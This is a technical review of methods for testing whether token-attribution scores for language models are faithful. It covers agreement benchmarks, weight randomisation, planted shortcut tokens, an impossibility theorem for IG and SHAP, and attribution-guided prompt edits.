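| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
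| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that divides up the logit, was best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. The gradient norm tied for best on the smaller BERT model but was barely better than random on Llama. Arras and colleagues used two versions of the gradient norm and reported the better one, so the choice of version doesn't explain its weak result on Llama.

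No method put more than 41% of its positive score on the subject. This is a shortfall by the benchmark's standard, but other words may also affect the choice of verb form. On Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the marker at the start of the text.

A measure based on the sign of the scores gave very different results. Under this measure, a score is correct if it is positive for the subject, or zero or negative for any other token. Random scores got about 0.50, and most methods did worse. The gradient norm got 0.04 on BERT because its scores are always positive, so they are correct only for the subject, which makes up roughly 4% of the tokens. Arras and colleagues conclude that this measure rests on a poor assumption.

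Errors in the labels can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues labelled the first subject in each sentence as the decisive token, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small (the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank) was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. The parser Arras and colleagues used also makes some mistakes, but they don't expect these to affect the comparison between methods.

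Even a perfect label only identifies the word that should determine the verb form, and a model can predict the right form in another way. Arras and colleagues give the example "The officers that love the skater smile". The subject is "officers", but "love" is also plural, so a model could predict "smile" from "love" alone. The benchmark would then mark a faithful attribution as wrong. Changing "officers" to "officer" while keeping "love" would show which word the model uses. A stricter benchmark would keep only sentences in which changing the subject's number reverses which verb form the model assigns the higher probability.

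### HETA's mixed paragraphs

Pramanik and colleagues built a test set for HETA from 2,000 paragraphs, each made of two unrelated parts. The first part comes from a summary of a story, and the second comes from a science text that contains the answer to a question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis takes place mainly in leaves. The question is where in the plant photosynthesis takes place, and the attribution explains the first token of the answer.

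Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the tokens in the science text that are necessary to answer the question. The test set uses only the tokens both marked. The two models agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means identical labels. Two human experts labelled 200 of the examples for comparison. They judged about 93% of the tokens in the final labels correct, and the final labels included about 88% of the tokens the experts had marked.

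The alignment measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), subtracts the score on the story from the score on the evidence:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{evidence}} s_i - \sum_{j \in \text{story}} s_j$$

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text instead sums over the tokens that the attribution selects as important in each part. In both versions, the scores $s$ for the whole paragraph add up to 1. If no score is negative, DSA is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the entire score falls on the evidence.

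HETA's reported DSA is between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models. ReAGent, the next-best method, gets between 3.35 and 3.78, and IG gets between −0.41 and −0.28. Mixed signs can't explain HETA's results, because its scores are never negative. Scores with mixed signs could produce values as high as HETA's. For example, 3 on the evidence and −2 on the story add up to one and give a DSA of 5.

The paper doesn't mention any scaling that would explain the difference. An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, has the same sum-to-one rule and the same values. If all the values were multiplied by the same constant, the ranking of the methods still holds, but the size of HETA's advantage is unclear. A reported value of 5 would mean a difference of 0.5 if the constant were 10 and 0.05 if it were 100. If the scaling varied between methods, the ranking would be unreliable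 too.

Even with a corrected scale, any method that favours the start of the text would lose points automatically, because the story always comes first. Attention rollout, which tends to favour the first token, had the lowest DSA on all four models. Putting the science text first in half the paragraphs would show how much of this result comes from position.

The models may also have learned the answers in training. The largest model in the test, with 70 billion parameters, has probably learned where photosynthesis takes place, and it might predict "leaves" without using the science text. An attribution that gave this text low scores could then be right but would get a low DSA. Zhang and colleagues' test avoids this problem by using an invented password. For the science questions, an experimenter could delete the evidence, measure the probability of the answer again, and keep only the questions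 where it falls sharply.

Better labels can't solve this problem. Pramanik and colleagues asked the two labelling models to mark the tokens necessary for a correct answer, so the labels describe the text. Close agreement between the labellers, or between the labellers and people, shows that they found the evidence reliably, but it doesn't show what GPT-J or Llama used to produce the answer.

### Randomising the weights

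A negative control tests a method in a situation where a good result would be suspicious. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, popularised one that replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers and computes the attributions again. This destroys what the model learned, so if the attributions stay almost the same, they can't be describing that learning.

Attention rollout shows how a method could fail. In the earlier two-token example, it gave the first token almost all the credit after 32 layers. Randomising the weights doesn't remove the causal mask, so if random weights made the model divide its attention evenly instead, the first token would still get about 99.99% of the credit and the two heatmaps would look identical.

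Some similarity between the heatmaps is legitimate. Even in a model with random weights, the last token's vector reaches the output directly through the residual stream, so a correct attribution can give that token a high score both before and after randomisation. Gradient × input also multiplies the gradient by the embeddings, so if the experimenter randomises only the layers above them, tokens with large embeddings will tend to score highly both times. Comparing the trained model with several randomised copies shows how much similarity to expect from these causes.

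A faithful saliency method must pass the control, but passing is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, because it would produce a different heatmap for each set of weights.

Randomised models could also provide a better baseline for the password test. A LLaMA 2 model with random weights can't retrieve "Yin". If a method still had a hit ratio well above 7.5% at 1,000 tokens on this model, the excess would come from the position of the correct tokens or other features of the prompt. Subtracting that excess would give a fairer estimate of what the method finds in the trained model.

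Ding and Koehn describe complementary tests in which the attribution scores should stay the same. In one, they train a smaller model to imitate the original and measure the correlation between the two models' attributions. In the other, they swap words without changing the relevant grammar, such as replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy". The second test is easier to interpret. In the first, the smaller model may learn to give the same answers in a different way, so a low correlation could reflect a real difference between the models rather than a fault in the attribution method. Their small transformer, for example, had 4 layers, compared with 16 in the original.

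### Planting a shortcut

The tests based on grammar and labelled evidence assume that the model uses the information it should. An experimenter can avoid this assumption by training the model to rely on a chosen token. Arras and colleagues recommend such synthetic tests to complement their own benchmark, because the tests give more control over models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. They cite *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022), which sets out a procedure for text classifiers.

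Suppose an experimenter wants to test attributions for film reviews:

1. Add a meaningless token, such as "zq", to some of the training reviews and label all of those reviews positive.
2. Train the model on the altered data.
3. Add "zq" to clearly negative reviews that the model hasn't seen, and check that its predictions change to positive.
4. Compute attributions for those predictions and record how highly each method ranks "zq".

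The agreement benchmark and HETA's test set lack the third step, which shows by intervention that the token determines the output. A method that ranks "zq" low has therefore missed a token the model uses. People also have no reason to expect "zq" to matter, so a method can't succeed just by highlighting words that look important to them.

The same procedure can work for an autoregressive model. The experimenter could fine-tune the model to give a particular answer whenever the prompt contains the planted token, then confirm that adding and removing the token switches the answer. The rule can also involve two planted tokens, where either one is enough or both are required. This tests how a saliency method handles redundancy and interactions when the decisive tokens are known.

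Tests with planted shortcuts leave some uncertainty about how well a method explains ordinary predictions. Fine-tuning changes the model, and a single token that completely determines the answer is unusually easy to find. A method that finds "zq" every time may still do poorly on an answer that depends a little on each of fifty words. Varying the strength of the shortcut would help. If only 70% of the training reviews containing "zq" were labeled positive, the model would probably combine the token with the rest of the text, and the experimenter could check whether a method's score for "zq" rises and falls with the measured effect of adding it.

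## Whether attributions predict what the model will do

A planted shortcut shows whether a method can find a token that the experimenter already knows about. People who use attributions want to learn something new, such as whether an answer would change if one paragraph of the prompt said something else. The strictest test of a set of scores is therefore to use them to predict the effect of a change that played no part in computing them, then make the change and compare the result. Leave-one-out scores, for example, are computed by removing single tokens, so this test has to use other changes, such as removing pairs of tokens or replacing tokens.

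### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing at some forecasts. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the baseline value.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score comes only from its own function.
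- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Three functions of one input show how they can fail. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score of $x$ | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
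| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

IG and SHAP give $x$ a score of 1 in every row. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. A user who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

The proof generalises this example. Completeness ties the scores to the model's output at the input and at the baseline, but not to its slope near the input. In a rich class of models, a function's slope near the input can change in any direction while both outputs stay the same. If the method averages over many baselines, adjusting the function elsewhere keeps that average the same. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of functions that each take one input, and each function can be changed separately in this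 way without changing any score.

Any rule that uses the scores to predict whether the output will rise must then make the same prediction for the first function and the third. In the worst case, its rates of correctly identifying rising outputs and correctly identifying the others add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several practical tasks, including finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature and telling people how to change an unfavourable decision.

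The same difficulty arises when users of language models delete words, which they do more often than they nudge embeddings. IG and Shapley values give each token 0.5 for the earlier functions for redundant tokens, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and for tokens needed together, $x_1 x_2$, and also for the average, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Removing one token lowers these outputs by 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively.

### What the theorem leaves open

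The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that IG fails on a particular trained model. If that model is nearly linear around the prompt, its IG scores will predict changes well, but you can't tell from the scores whether it is nearly linear there.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that break one of its conditions. The plain gradient distinguishes the three functions, with slopes of 0.5, 0 and −1, and correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes. Leave-one-out isn't complete, and AttnLRP loses relevance in softmax. The proof leaves open whether these methods predict the effects of large changes any better. Completeness also guarantees one correct prediction, the effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline.

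Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that once users have stated the task precisely, they can often query the model directly. For example, a single evaluation at 2.1 distinguishes the three functions. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether an answer depends on a paragraph can delete the paragraph and run the model again.

However, querying the model directly shows only the effects of the changes someone thinks to try. A 1,000-token prompt contains 499,500 pairs of tokens and has far more possible rewordings. Attribution scores can still help choose which changes to try. This is less demanding than forecasting what the model will do, because a shortlist only has to include the right candidates.

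### When methods agree with one another

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions are confirmed when IG, SHAP and gradient × input all pick out the same parts of a model's computation. They studied features inside GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, rather than input tokens. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

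Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used the attribution methods to explain the probe. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the gap between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful". With a non-linear probe, the rankings from the three methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the measured effects were much lower:

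| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| IG | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

With a linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so they agreed perfectly, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was only −0.05. Methods that share a target, a baseline and assumptions can also produce the same errors.

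The low correlations are weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's output. A feature may help a probe recognise a positive review without influencing which word GPT-2 writes next. An accurate explanation of the probe would then predict GPT-2's output poorly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. They either deleted the only sentiment word or added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, then checked whether the features whose activity had changed received higher scores. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random scores. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's logit gap moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions.

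They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The scores are for the edited sentence, where many of the deleted sentiment word's features are inactive, and a linear probe gives an inactive feature the same score whether the word was just deleted or was never there. For insertions, scores averaged over 2,000 other reviews did equally well, at 0.792, so a general list of sentiment features was enough to find the inserted ones.

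### Explaining failures on benchmarks

Contrastive attribution explains the gap between two candidate tokens, so it can be used to ask why a model wrote a particular wrong token instead of a better one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* on 926 failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. The failures came from four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MATH for mathematics, EvalPlus for code, and GAIA2 for agents that use tools in a simulated environment.

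For each failure, four language models proposed the earliest wrong token and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would put the model back on a correct path, and required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. Only 17% of the GAIA2 failures, about 20% of those on IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41% of those on MATH met these conditions. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two-thirds of all failures were excluded because no suitable replacement existed. The method is therefore of little use when replacing a single token doesn't let the model recover.

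Two researchers read the AttnLRP heatmaps for the remaining cases. Input scores alone revealed a pattern in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers. In one, the model had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose the wrong next digit. This was an arithmetic mistake, and a score for each token doesn't describe the arithmetic.

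In a closer analysis of 57 cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, input scores offered no clue in 23. This gives only a rough success rate, but if it held for every case that passed the filters, input scores would explain about one in seven of the original failures on those benchmarks.

The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. For example, when prompted for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the prompt counted little against this choice, whereas for the 4-billion-parameter model it counted clearly against the comma.

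Such a reading is plausible, but it is a human judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on whether the scores explained the failure in only 47% to 71% of cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of 34 coding failures.

Tan and colleagues also took 60 failures and masked the highest-scored tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with gradients, which failed in two cases. They did not include a random baseline, and they counted any change in the first choice as a success, even if the new token was also wrong.

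Masking the top-scored tokens also can't confirm the most common diagnosis, that some other token had too little influence. It shows that those tokens supported the wrong choice. Confirming the diagnosis requires an experiment that strengthens the neglected token.

### Edits guided by attribution

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. One maths problem describes a dance class of 20 students, in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A distilled DeepSeek model calculated the jazz share as 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When they increased the model's attention to the word "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60%.

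They repeated this on 50 problems that the model had got wrong by misreading the question, and 45 of the answers became correct. But they chose the words to emphasise by hand, so the result shows that changing attention can repair mistakes, not that the scores from Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) can find those words.

Other experiments do use scores to choose the edit. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, introduced Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) and tested it this way. TDD applies the model's final matrix at every position, which gives next-token probabilities after each word of the prompt. With $r_i$ for the probability of the target token minus that of an alternative after token $i$, the forward score is

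$$c_i = r_i - r_{i-1}$$

For the prompt "Joel complains about those", the target could be "drivers" and the alternative "driver". If the gap between them is 0.01 after "about" and 0.21 after "those" (invented values), then "those" scores 0.20. One run gives all the forward scores. The backward version starts with only the last token of the prompt and adds the earlier ones one at a time, which takes a run for each token. The bidirectional version adds the forward and backward scores.

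Because of the causal mask, the forward version measures the effect of adding tokens to an empty prompt from first to last. The backward version does the same from last to first. Half the bidirectional score is therefore a Shapley estimate from only two of the possible orders, apart from the treatment of the empty prompt. When the model needs two facts together, the forward version therefore credits the later fact, the backward version credits the earlier one, and the bidirectional version credits both equally.

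Feng and colleagues first used the scores to reduce toxic output. In 1,225 prompts known to provoke it, they scored each token's influence on the model's predictions for a list of toxic words, then replaced the top 15% of tokens with spaces. GPT-2's average toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.20 with bidirectional TDD and to 0.24 with a contrastive gradient norm. They then replaced the highest-scored token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative" or "positive". Inserting "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from 48% to 87% with TDD and to 84% with the gradient norm.

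Zhang and colleagues repeated both experiments on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters:

| Scores that chose the edit | Toxicity | Negative after steering | Positive after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| TDD | 0.36 | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| ABO | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

ABO did best at every task, but the ranking of the other methods depended on the task. AT2 came second at reducing toxicity and last at producing negative text, while TokenSHAP did the reverse.

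### A lever and a cause

A successful edit shows that replacing the chosen token can change the output, but the original token may have had nothing to do with the original output. Suppose a model continues "The committee will meet on" with a cheerful sentence, and replacing "committee" with "negative" makes the continuation gloomy. The word "negative" produced the gloom, but the cheerful sentence may not have depended on "committee".

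Much of the sentiment result may come from the inserted word, since using the gradient norm instead of TDD produced most of the same shift on GPT-2. TDD did better by three percentage points for negative text and eight for positive text. Feng and colleagues argue, from controls with swapped tokens and random scores, that this advantage comes from finding the right tokens, but the right tokens here are those whose replacement has the greatest effect.

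The toxicity experiment is closer to a causal test because it removes words without adding an opinion. Toxicity could still fall because the removal changes the topic or makes the prompt incoherent. Blanking the same number of nouns and adjectives with low attribution scores would show how much of the fall comes from these side effects.

Zhang and colleagues take the repairs in the maths problems as strong evidence that the model had overlooked the critical words. But extra attention to "remaining" could instead have compensated for a weakness elsewhere, much as underlining a word can help a reader who saw it but misunderstood the sentence. Increasing attention to other words in the question by the same amount would help to separate these explanations, as would checking whether the model's attention to the critical word was lower in problems it got wrong than in similar ones it got right.

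Finding a change that improves the output is enough for someone who only wants a better result from one prompt, but knowing whether the fault will return in other prompts requires knowing its cause.

### Training models so that attributions hold

Madsen and colleagues propose making accurate forecasts a design requirement. For a stated family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with a mask, the forecast may miss by no more than a tolerance $\xi$:

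$$\lvert \Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y \rvert \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change predicted from the scores without running the model on the altered input. If the predicted effect of masking "black" is to lower the logit of "noir" by 3, and the tolerance is 0.5, the prediction succeeds if the measured fall is between 2.5 and 3.5. Successful predictions for masking would not support a prediction about replacing "black" with "white", because replacement belongs to a different family of input changes.

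Their main example, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens. This meets their other condition, that training must cover the interventions. During training, each block of text had its own randomly chosen share of masked tokens, so the model saw many partly masked contexts and learned to treat a mask as roughly "no information here".

Steerling-8B's input attributions come from IG with the mask's embedding as the baseline. In training, the model sees only the two ends of the path between the mask and the real token, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made of states seen in training. The unseen states in between don't matter if only one token moves at a time, as in sequential IG. In ordinary IG, all the tokens move together, so how the attribution is divided among them depends on blends of embeddings that masking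 never produces.

The impossibility theorem still applies to IG with a trained mask. The mask makes the test inputs more like those the model saw in training, but complete and linear scores can still fail to predict the effects of changes other than the one from baseline to input.

The proposal gives a firmer guarantee for concepts inside the model. Before the final matrix $W$, Steerling-8B writes its internal vector as a sum of three parts. $\hat{k}$ comes from concepts that people can name, $\hat{u}$ from other learned concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. With $W_y$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token $y$, the logit divides in the same way:

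$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

If a concept contributes 2 to a logit at the model's last step, removing it there, with everything else fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 2, because the model computes the logit by adding up such contributions. This prediction covers only the last step. It doesn't show which words in the prompt activated the concept or what would happen if someone altered an earlier layer.

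The restrictions reduce capability only slightly. Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the loss in capability did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

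Their four measures of interpretability also improved as the models grew. They cover how well the model detects concepts, how separate the named and unnamed concepts are, how much of each prediction passes through them, and whether each concept points to related words. None measures how closely a token's score predicts the effect of masking that token, so the scaling results support the method's claims about concepts much more than its claims about input tokens.

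### Whether it helps to know which inputs mattered

Even a perfectly faithful attribution might be of little practical use. An engineer could object that the scores describe only inputs already collected, so they are little guide to how the model will behave on very different ones. For the collected inputs, the engineer could run the model on many examples and see which features go with which behaviour. On this view, attribution is worth using only if it works better than careful testing, and researchers have rarely compared the two.

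The best argument for using attributions is that they can narrow down which tokens to test. The GAIA2 inputs that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 tokens, so removing each token in turn would take more than 12,000 runs for a single failure. An AttnLRP map takes one forward and one backward pass, and testing its ten highest-scored tokens takes ten more runs. Those runs show whether the shortlist contains the cause, and if it does, the engineer has found it with about a thousandth of the runs needed to test every token.

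Some evidence suggests that such a shortlist helps people. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people token attributions for a language classifier to help them find inputs that would fool it. Using the scores as a guide, people made small changes to existing texts and found new failures. The search took a lot of human effort and stayed close to the original texts, so the result addresses only part of the objection. A fuller test would give two groups of engineers the same failures and the same number of model runs, provide attributions to only one group, and compare how many causes each group confirms.
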